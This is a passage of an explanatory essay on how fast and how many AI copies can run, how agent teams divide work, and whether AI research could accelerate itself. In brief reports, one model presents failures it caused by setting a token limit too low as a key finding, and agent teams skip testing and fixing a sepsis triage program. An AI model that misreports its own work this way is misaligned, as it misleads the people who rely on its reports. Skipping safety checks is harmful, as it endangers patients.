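A copy runs fastest on about 26 chips. With 100, it is slower because the chips spend most of their time waiting for one another. On this hardware, spending more won't make a copy of the same model faster without some change in method. The calculation is crude but roughly right, since the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips in 2024 ran Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second.

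Spare hardware is therefore much more useful for running more copies than for making each copy faster. Erdil compared three generations of NVIDIA chips running Llama 3 70B and put their maximum speeds at 105, 132 and 152 tokens per second, an increase of only 45% over two generations. The number of chips needed to run the model at a given cost per token halved with each generation. A laboratory with a thousandfold surplus of such chips could run a thousand times as many copies, but it could not speed up a single copy by the same factor.

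Larger models are also slower. Erdil finds that for models that use all their weights for every token, speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so a model 100 times as large runs at about a tenth of the speed. If the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights runs at 400 tokens per second, the rule gives 135 for the version with 70 billion and 56 for the one with 405 billion, close to what providers achieved.

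Dean forecasts that in early 2027, copies of a model with about 10 trillion active weights will run at 230 tokens per second. That is about 140 times as many weights as Llama 3 70B, so under the square-root rule, H100s would run the model at only about 20 tokens per second. Dean's speeds depend on chips designed for running models and on better methods.

Such chips already exist. According to Erdil, Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory on each chip, and spreads the model across several of them so that the weights never have to come from separate memory. A model the size of Kimi K2.6, with 500 gigabytes of weights, would need at least 12 wafers. But memory speed is only part of the explanation. Groq's specialised chip can read its memory about 24 times as fast as an H100, yet Erdil notes that Groq's service was generally only two to three times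 as fast as the best NVIDIA-based one.

Communication between chips has the most room for improvement. Erdil's simple model assumes that each message takes a microsecond, long enough for light to travel 300 metres. Neighbouring chips are much closer together than that, so most of the delay comes from switches and software. The classic argument is right that physics allows much faster thinking than people or today's models manage, but engineers have to remove these delays one at a time.

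### Faster replies mean less total output

Providers could serve each customer faster than they do, but they would produce fewer tokens overall. Epoch AI's 2026 model of an NVIDIA rack running Kimi K2.6 shows why. Suppose that every user sends 8,000 tokens and wants 1,000 back:

1. Reading the weights for a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 0.87 seconds, however many users share the batch.
2. Each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds for reading that user's own working memory, and about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic.
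3. The chips can do arithmetic for one request while they wait on memory for another, so the batch takes as long as the slower of the two jobs.

milliseconds per batch = the larger of (869 + 0.5 × users) and (1.5 × users)

The two are equal at about 870 users. Below that number, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time, and adding users makes better use of them. Above it, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users only slows everyone down.

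| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 400 | 940 | 370,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 670,000 |
| 2,000 | 330 | 670,000 |

Cutting the batch from 870 users to 100 makes each reply about 40% faster and reduces total output to a sixth. Each token then costs about six times as much, since the rack costs the same to run. Hanson's constant price for an hour of thought doesn't hold here, because running a copy faster leaves much of the hardware idle.

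These speeds are far higher than any real rack achieves, because the calculation leaves out communication between chips. When Epoch AI fitted its model to test runs, the chips reached only 30% of their rated memory speed, and each step took an extra five milliseconds. That delay alone would limit a copy to 200 steps per second. The trade-off remains, but the fixed delay raises the most efficient batch size, because a larger batch spreads the delay over more users.

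Long contexts, however, lower the number of users at which arithmetic becomes the limit, from 870 to about 130 at 25,000 tokens of input. They also raise the cost of each token, and larger batches cannot fix this because every copy has to reread its own working memory. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, has to read 36 gigabytes of working memory for each new token when the context is 100,000 tokens long. At $2 an hour for an H100, those reads cost at least $6 per million tokens.

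### Several tokens from one step

One technique gets around the rule that a model must finish each token before it starts the next. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses what the large one will write:

1. The small model writes the next few tokens, say five.
2. The large model checks all five in one pass, which it can do because the guessed text already exists.
3. The system accepts the guesses in order until the first one that fails the check. It replaces that token with one from the large model and throws away the rest.
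4. The small model starts guessing again from there.

The check is randomized so that the finished text follows exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written every token itself, and the user gets it sooner.

The gain depends on how often the guesses pass. If each has a probability *a* of passing and the small model guesses *g* tokens at a time, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per pass as:

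tokens per pass = (1 − *a*^*g*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

In tests on the Llama models, Erdil found that the large model accepted between 70% and 90% of the small model's guesses. At 80%, with five guesses at a time, the formula gives about 3.4 tokens per pass of the large model. The speed-up is less than 3.4 times because the small model also takes time to run. In his cost model, the speed of Llama 3.1 405B rises from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while the cost rises only from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens.

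Epoch AI thinks most major providers already use speculative decoding, so the speeds measured in 2026 probably include its benefit. The technique works best on predictable text. When a model is working out something new, a small model may not be able to guess its tokens, which would make the speed-up smaller on the hardest parts of a problem.

### From tokens to finished work

How long a job takes depends only partly on how fast the model generates tokens. Cerebras tested GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable office work, at standard speed and in Ultrafast mode. Ultrafast mode generated tokens up to 14 times as fast, but Er reports that the tasks finished only 5.6 times as fast.

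A simple formula explains the difference:

speed-up of the whole task = 1 ÷ (share of time spent on other things + share spent writing tokens ÷ token speed-up)

If the tokens really came 14 times as fast throughout, a 5.6-fold speed-up means the model originally spent about 88% of its time writing tokens and 12% on everything else. Even if writing tokens had taken no time, the tasks would then have run less than nine times as fast. The remaining 12% would include opening files, running programs and waiting for them to finish.

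The number of tokens a job needs matters as much as how fast they are written. OpenAI reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. Judging by OpenAI's 14-fold figure, GPT-5.6 Sol writes about 54 tokens per second at standard speed, which is similar to Astra's speed. Most of the time saved must therefore come from something else, such as using fewer tokens or fewer steps. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra used the fewest tokens of any agent in its coding index, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the newer models need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks.

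Some delays come from outside the model. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning. The company expects Ultrafast to let them fit several rounds into a working day, because the model can gather results and help plan the next round sooner. But an experiment that needs ten hours of computing will still take ten hours. In OpenAI's account of using Ultrafast to deal with system failures, engineers are still responsible for judgement and for deploying fixes, so the work has to wait for them too.

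Suppose that fixing a fault in a large program takes an engineer eight hours. At GPT-5's rate for software work, a copy would need between 800,000 and eight million tokens. Suppose it also has to wait an hour in total for tests to run, and half an hour for a colleague to answer a question. For a middle case of two million tokens at 60 tokens per second:

2,000,000 ÷ 60 = 33,000 seconds, or 9.3 hours

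9.3 + 1.5 = 10.8 hours

Measured by token speed alone, this copy thinks seven times as fast as the engineer, but it takes longer to finish the job. The table shows the same calculation for other speeds and token counts.

| Speed | 800,000 tokens | 2 million tokens | 8 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tokens per second (standard) | 5.2 hours | 10.8 hours | 38.5 hours |
| 150 tokens per second (fast mode) | 3.0 hours | 5.2 hours | 16.3 hours |
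| 750 tokens per second (Ultrafast) | 1.8 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.5 hours |

At 90 times human thinking pace, the copy finishes about 2 to 4.5 times as fast as the engineer. In the middle case, the output tokens would cost $80 at GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price and $240 on Ultrafast, rising to $480 in March 2027. Newer models probably need fewer tokens than GPT-5 did, which would move them towards the left of the table.

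The copy could also save time by doing something useful while the tests run, or by handing parts of the job to other copies. If it can do neither, the job will take at least an hour and a half, even for an emulation running a million times as fast as a person.

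## What can many fast copies do that a few cannot?

A million human-equivalent workers can do about a million times as much as one when the work splits into separate tasks, such as answering customer questions. A headcount overstates their output when the steps of a job have to happen in order, or when many researchers pursue the same idea. How far the first human-level AI would start above a single person therefore depends partly on how well its copies can share the work.

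### Jobs that don't divide

Suppose a research job would take one copy 100 days at human speed. Eighty of those days are separate calculations that any number of copies can share, and the other 20 are a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. Ten copies would finish in 28 days, because they cut the 80 days to eight but cannot shorten the chain. One copy running at ten times human speed would finish in ten days, because speed shortens both parts.

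Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share that cannot be split + share that can be split ÷ number of copies)

| Workforce | Days to finish | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 copy at human speed | 100 | 1 |
| 10 copies at human speed | 28 | 3.6 |
| 1 copy at 10 times human speed | 10 | 10 |
| 1 million copies at human speed | 20 | 5 |
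| 1 million copies at 10 times human speed | 2 | 50 |

If 20% of a job cannot be split, a million copies can do it at most five times as fast as one copy. If only 1% cannot be split, the limit is 100 times. This weakens the argument from spare hardware, because extra chips are much better for running more copies than for speeding each one up.

Amdahl's law applies to a single job of fixed size, though. A laboratory with a million copies could give each one its own 100-day job, rather than putting them all on the same job, and finish a million jobs in 100 days.

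### Duplicated research

Research has a further problem, which is that people working at the same time often try the same things. Economists describe this with a parameter, usually written λ (lambda), that the growth economist Charles Jones used in the 1990s:

effective research effort = (number of researchers)^λ

If λ = 1, researchers don't duplicate each other's work, and twice as many do twice as much, while at λ = 0 extra researchers add nothing. Anders Sandberg's guess that 10,000 people cannot do in one year what 1,000 people do in ten fits any λ below 1. At λ = 0.5, the 10,000 would do about a third as much in one year as the 1,000 do in ten.

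Running a researcher faster doesn't add duplication, so speed multiplies the result directly. The table compares two workforces that each equal a million human-equivalent workers:

| λ | 1 million copies at human speed | 10,000 copies at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | 32,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Nobody knows the right value for AI copies. It could be lower than for people, because copies with the same weights may tend to have the same ideas, or higher, because one coordinator can tell each group of copies to try something different.

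### Advantages that copies have over people

A developer needs only the chips to add a thousand copies of an AI, whereas a company hiring a thousand engineers has to find them, interview them, persuade them to move and wait while they learn how the company works. Every new copy has all the skills of the existing ones. The developer can also assemble a workforce for a few days and then use the chips for something else.

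Copies may also be able to share what they learn. If a developer trains a model a little further on new material (fine-tuning), the developer can load the new weights into every copy, whereas human engineers each have to learn a new tool for themselves.

Readers of the 2024 estimate of 1.2 million copies disagreed about how much that many copies could do. A sceptic argued that a developer could not merge a million copies, each tuned on a different task, into one model that does all million tasks equally well. Tuning a model on one task tends to make it worse at others, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

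The reply was that developers already merge updates whenever they train a large model. Thousands of chips each work out adjustments from different data, and the training software combines them, even when some are slightly out of date. Working copies could do something similar. Whenever a copy met something new or difficult, it would send a few kilobytes of text to a central cluster, which would keep training the model and send out updates often enough that no copy was more than a few hours behind.

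The sceptic answered that ordinary training works because all the chips train on the same mix of data. A model trained only on DNA sequences might predict DNA better than one of the same size that also had to learn computer code. If developers preferred such specialists, the copies would no longer share one set of weights, and an update for one kind would not suit the others. Supporters replied that specialists of the same kind could still share updates with one another.

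Much of what copies learn may not need to go into the weights. A copy that searches part of a problem and finds nothing can report that in a sentence. But copies with the same weights won't necessarily understand each other. As the sceptic pointed out, programmers sometimes cannot follow code they wrote the night before.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used a very large team of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the steps:

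1. OpenAI gave an unreleased model several unsolved problems. It set some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids with no viscosity, in approximately 50 hours.
3. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on.
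5. A group of about 10,000 agents found a proof that the flow can break down, 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, alleges that OpenAI adopted their method after hearing of their progress, which OpenAI denies.

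The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens, or about 540,000 human working days of thought at 240,000 tokens per day. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to 100 years of work for a single copy. They sent each other 2.7 million messages, one for every 48,000 tokens, so they apparently did most of their thinking separately and exchanged results occasionally.

This is strong evidence that copies can compress a great deal of work into a few days, but it does not show that the work needed 10,000 of them. Many groups must have pursued approaches that led nowhere, and OpenAI's account gives no comparison with a smaller team. The model was also significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so better thinking explains part of the result. Some steps happened in order, since the Navier–Stokes agents built on the earlier result. People also chose the problems, moved the agents and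 decided when to share ideas.

Mathematics also suits large teams of agents unusually well, because they could do nearly everything by thinking and running code, and a computer could check the final proof.

### Searching a database too large for people

Anthropic gave its agents a job that is easier to divide. They searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why this work suits many copies. Ordinary software can search such a database only for features specified in advance. Human experts can notice oddities that nobody specified, but there are too few experts to look at everything.

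Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input. It used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens, equivalent to at most about 900 days of human thought. In each task, one agent did the work and another reviewed it. The agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent people 19 reports.

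One report described an unknown system in viruses that infect bacteria. An agent reading the raw DNA had noticed a repeating pattern similar to CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's scientists then tested the system in the lab, but still did not know its function when they announced it.

It is unclear how independently Claude made the discovery. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with making it under only high-level direction from scientists. But The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes a University of Copenhagen expert whose team had been sharing its research with Claude and who said the finding matched their work.

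The agents finished the search in less than a day, but the next steps can go only as fast as the laboratory work. More copies could produce more candidates but would not speed up the tests.

### When teams do worse

Large teams can also do worse than a single copy. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web browsing, software engineering and financial analysis. Each team had the same total compute as the single agent.

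Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent on financial analysis, which splits into separate parts. Every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%, on a planning game in which each move depends on earlier ones. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks that a single agent already got right more than 45% of the time.

Kim and colleagues attribute the losses largely to communication. A single agent has everything it has seen in one working memory, while team members lose some of what they know when they compress it into messages. Errors also multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked independently, but only about fourfold when a coordinator checked the work before combining it.

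A developer with spare hardware would not face the same restriction on compute and could give every agent in a team as much as a single agent would have. This should reduce the losses, but it could not remove those that come from splitting up a chain of reasoning.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents check less when they work in teams. The researchers asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between them.

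With Claude Mythos Preview, programs built by teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs built by one agent, by 59 percentage points. Each agent on a team mostly kept to its own part. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents across the models tested.

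Neither group chat nor peer review among the agents reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, let it change anyone's files, and have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

These results come only from Claude models, and because the goals conflicted, a low safety score partly reflects a choice to save money. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gap was 3 to 17 points, and unequal checking explained it less well. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there but the largest on sepsis, so a better model did not reliably make a better team. Still, the remedy was fairly simple, which suggests that large AI workforces need organising but the problem is not a fixed limit on their size.

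### Could copies speed up AI research?

The most important use of many copies might be to improve AI itself. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a system that can do everything an AI researcher does. Soon after building it, the developer could run many times more copies of it than there are leading human AI researchers. Forethought concludes that AI would then progress much faster than today, even if the developer bought no more chips.

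Progress might also keep accelerating. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. In Forethought's model, progress speeds up if software efficiency more than doubles each time the developer's total research effort to date doubles, and slows down if it less than doubles.

Forethought estimates that the efficiency of both training and running language models has doubled about every six months. It thinks efficiency has probably grown faster than the research effort needed to improve it, which would make progress accelerate.

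In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such growth would last. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of computer chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and only a huge increase in spending and staff kept Moore's law going.

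The chip example weakens Forethought's case less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, chips went through about 21 doublings in that period, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. If better chips had automatically produced more chip researchers, as better AI software would produce more AI researchers, progress would have accelerated. Thorstad's objection about how long growth lasts is harder to answer. He points to a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated past population growth to an infinite population by 2026.

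### Do experiments set the limit?

AI research also consists largely of running experiments, which need chips. A million automated researchers with no more chips than before might spend most of their time waiting for results. The compute forecast behind *AI 2027* already accounts for this by allocating almost six times as much compute to experiments as to the automated researchers.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection with a formula that economists use for production with two inputs:

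pace of progress = (0.5 × compute^ρ + 0.5 × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Labour here means the thinking that goes into research, whether people or AI do it. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily labour can replace compute. When it is below zero, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on progress, equal to 2^(−1/ρ) times today's pace, however many researchers there are. The table shows the result of adding labour while compute stays the same:

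| ρ | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's pace | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 4.9 times | 5.6 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 109 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 32 times | 1,000 times | no limit |

Epoch AI, which made this objection, cited an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to ρ = −0.4. Forethought reports that economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap progress at about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

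Forethought expects AI research to be less constrained than a factory. Economists typically study roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, and they count extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments, because each experiment needs less compute.

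A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count. Forethought replies that over the past decade the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving. That is good evidence that small experiments are useful, but weaker evidence about what would happen if total compute stopped growing, because researchers had rapidly growing numbers of chips throughout that decade.

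The main disagreement is about how much extra labour could speed up AI research before compute limits it. Forethought thinks a limit below ten times today's pace is implausible, based on conversations with AI researchers and ideas for using abundant labour, such as stopping unpromising experiments early. Nobody has measured ρ, the parameter for how easily labour can replace compute, for AI research. Forethought's best guess is between −0.2 and 0, which means compute would hardly limit progress at first but could limit it a great deal later.

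Training time is a separate obstacle, since each new generation of model could take months to train. Forethought thinks more efficient algorithms could shorten the runs. Allowing for compute limits, it gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could bring the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

Even a much smaller effect would be large by ordinary standards. At the manufacturing value of −0.4, a thousandfold increase in research labour would produce a year's worth of software progress in about 11 weeks. This estimate doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find.

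## Would the first all-round human-level system already be superhuman at much else?

Estimates of copies and speed treat one copy as equal to one person, but a real system is unlikely to match a person in every skill. Some of its skills will reach human level years before others and keep improving. By the time its weakest skill reaches that level, the system may do many parts of a job far better than anyone. It would then seem to start high even without spare hardware.

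### The uneven-skills argument

AI Impacts calls this the "uneven skills" argument and illustrates it with self-driving cars. A car has to be safe in every situation before anyone will let it replace a driver, so when it can do so depends on its worst ability. By then, it might be much better than people at noticing bicycles. Cycling could suddenly become safer when such cars became common, even though the cars had been gradually getting better at noticing bicycles for years.

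The same could happen with human-level AI. The first system to match people across a wide range of work would be much better than them at some of it, and there might be a discontinuity in those areas.

AI Impacts makes two replies. One is that the effect has little to do with AI in particular. Whenever one kind of process replaces another, the new one must be good enough in every necessary way and is probably much better in some. Such replacements are common, so if large discontinuities are rare, uneven skills must rarely cause them.

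That reply is weaker than when AI Impacts first made it, because the group's 2020 study found more jumps than its researchers had expected. The 1919 flight across the Atlantic looks like a case of uneven skills, because aeroplanes were already much faster than ships and lacked only the range to cross.

The other reply is that people rarely have to hand over a whole job at once. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. In general, people can use a machine's strong skills early and supply the missing ones themselves. AI Impacts admits that this doesn't work for every skill. If a computer is fast but can't drive safely, a human driver can't use its speed. Similarly, Atlantic passengers before 1919 couldn't combine an aeroplane's speed with a ship's range.

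AI Impacts considers the argument answered unless someone finds a trend of similar jumps elsewhere, or a reason why AI is a special case. It concedes that people could have overlooked such a trend, because these jumps look like uninteresting cases of a new thing going from zero to one.

### How uneven is AI in late 2026?

The best current models have some skills that very few people can match. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark. The same model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use.

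Models also still fail at things that almost anyone can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers chose their starting questions partly for how surprising it is when a leading model fails them, so the exam is better evidence of where gaps remain than of how often they matter.

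Letting models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. A developer could therefore use spare chips to make a model even better at mathematics, but might not be able to fix its weakness at understanding images that way.

Perception errors also caused most failures on two other tests. *TuringSpace* (2026) uses interactive puzzles like those websites use to block bots. Misreading the screenshot, most often by misjudging depth, caused 57.1% of the leading models' failures, while errors in acting on the screen caused only 7.4%. Even in puzzles that require mentally rotating, folding or cutting an object, misreading caused 35 of 63 failures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive questions about images by cause. Perception errors caused 53% of them, wrong inferences about things the image doesn't show directly caused 41%, and errors in abstract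 reasoning caused only 5%.

Models score higher than people on some visual tasks, though. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can work out how a scene changes when something in it moves. GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% of questions about relative position correctly, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions such as how many objects are near another one, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides sight into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of them, but was behind another model, Qwen-3.8-Max, in colour perception.

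Judgement is another weak point. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded six models on Epoch AI's own work by the standards it sets for its staff. There were 11 tasks, and each model got about as much background as a new employee and one attempt with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues say that if a person had submitted any of this work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or asked for revisions.

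The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that newer models also fell short of the employee standard in November, including the two that led Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

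OpenAI sees a similar pattern in its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users.

### Far above people, but close to its predecessor

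Current models therefore support the premise of the uneven-skills argument. If the next generation fixed every remaining weakness, it would match people at sight and judgement and be far better than nearly all of them at mathematics. But it would not necessarily be far above the previous generation. As an invented example, suppose a job needs four skills and a capable person scores 100 on each.

| Skill | Capable person | Last year's model | This year's model |
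|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100 | 300 | 330 |
| Programming | 100 | 180 | 200 |
| Reading images | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Judgement | 100 | 90 | 100 |

This year's model is the first that can do the whole job. It is more than three times as good as a person at mathematics, but only about 10% better than last year's model at each skill, which is an ordinary year's progress. Mathematicians already got most of the benefit last year by supplying the judgement that the earlier model lacked.

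AI's mathematical successes of 2026 show that systems can become superhuman at some tasks before they match people at everything. Models could solve the Navier–Stokes problem without first becoming good employees because people chose the problem and managed the agents. The first system to match people at everything will inherit that ability from its predecessors.

New models have also improved on older ones by much less than their best scores suggest. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a two-point lead is less than two months of progress. Astra's 170 in mathematics was a record, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable's 167.

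The comparison with people still matters for safety, because the first system that could plan and act without help would also have every skill its predecessors had, including dangerous ones. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra already scores 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench.

### When would the last skill still bring a jump?

The table leaves out the important change that this year's model can do the job without the human help last year's needed. If that help was slowing everything else down, removing it could make overall performance jump even though no single skill had.

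Suppose a job would take a person ten hours. A model can do nine hours' worth of it at ten times human speed, but a person has to do the remaining hour. Together they finish in 1.9 hours. Once the model learns the last skill and does that part at the same speed, it finishes in one hour, so the improvement is 1.9-fold. In general, if the steps happen in order:

jump = speed × human share + (1 − human share)

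Here, speed is how many times faster the model works than a person, and the human share is the part of the job, measured in a person's working time, that the model can't do.

| Human share before the last skill | Model at 10 times human speed | Model at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5-fold | 50-fold |
| 10% | 1.9-fold | 11-fold |
| 1% | 1.1-fold | 2-fold |

The jump is large only if the model is very fast and people were still doing a substantial part of the work just before the last skill arrived. If the human share of the work has shrunk to 1%, most of the gain has already happened. Replacing "speed" in the same formula with how many times cheaper the model is than a person gives the fall in cost.

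The human share of the work is already small in some projects. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to rebuild a famously hard 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden as a website. He thinks this would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game, so he had to give more feedback. The model fixed each problem in minutes but noticed none of them itself. If Mollick spent five hours on a project that would have taken a person 500, the human share was 1%. He also thinks a few hours of human work a week would be enough for a real attempt at running a business that Fable designed.

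Needing even a little human help could matter more to a developer with a lot of spare hardware. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 staff and enough chips to run a million human-equivalent AI workers. If each AI worker needs a tenth of one staff member's time, the staff can keep only 10,000 of them busy. Removing the need for help would let all million work, 100 times as many. If each needed only a thousandth of a staff member's time, the staff could already direct the whole million, and gaining the last skill needed to work without help would add almost nothing. Outside the laboratory, customers supply much of the direction, so the effect on the whole economy should be smaller than the effect on one developer's research.

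Reliability can also create a threshold. If a job has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes only about 5% of jobs. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. AI Impacts illustrates such thresholds with boats, which may improve steadily for a long time before one can reach the next island. The jump is smaller if the model can check its work and try again. Developers would also have to cut the error rate 30-fold to get from 97% to 99.9%, which would probably take several generations of models, each finishing more jobs than the last.

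Another proposed threshold is competition with people. AI might be worth little while it is slightly worse than people and a great deal once it is slightly better. AI Impacts replies that people vary widely in skill, and that the comparison between person and machine differs from task to task. The strategy game *Slay the Spire* illustrates the range in human skill. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of the time at its basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model wins 20% of games, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

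A single missing skill could still keep AI from doing many jobs. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, when five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. In *TuringSpace*, misjudging depth was the most common cause of failure for every model. If one such weakness keeps AI from doing thousands of kinds of work, fixing it could let AI do all of them within months.

So far, AI seems to be taking over work one piece at a time. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare AI's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from its test and partly automated it once models got good enough, while the other tasks still needed people.

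Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), at MIT FutureTech, tested for sudden gains. They contrast "crashing waves", in which AI abruptly becomes good at a small set of tasks, with "rising tides", in which it improves more steadily at many tasks together. Across more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 evaluations by people who work in the relevant jobs, they found little evidence of waves and substantial evidence of tides. Because all the tasks were text-based, the study could not show whether better AI vision would bring a wave.

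## Is the first system to reach a new level expensive to run?

The first human-level AI might need far more compute per task than current models do, although estimates of how many AI workers existing chips could run usually assume it would need about the same. Developers can often push a model beyond its usual ability by using much more compute each time it runs, so the first system to reach a new level may be expensive, slow and scarce.

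### Buying performance at run time

Developers can use extra compute to get better results by letting a model reason for longer, running many attempts at the same task, or using a larger model that does more arithmetic per token.

Longer reasoning lets a model check its work and abandon ideas that fail, but it can use a huge number of tokens, not all of them necessary. ARC Prize (2025), a foundation that tests AI on puzzles that are easy for people, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning. Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

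The gain from many attempts follows from simple probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a developer runs *n* of them independently:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, it has a 90% chance of solving it at least once in 45 tries, so a developer can get a far more capable system by paying 45 times as much to run it. This works only if there is a way to pick out the correct answer, such as a test that a program must pass, and it doesn't help with problems the model can never solve.

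The increases in compute multiply when developers combine these methods. A model that does three times as much arithmetic per token, writes ten times as many tokens and makes 20 attempts needs 600 times as much compute per task.

### OpenAI's o3 and the ARC puzzles

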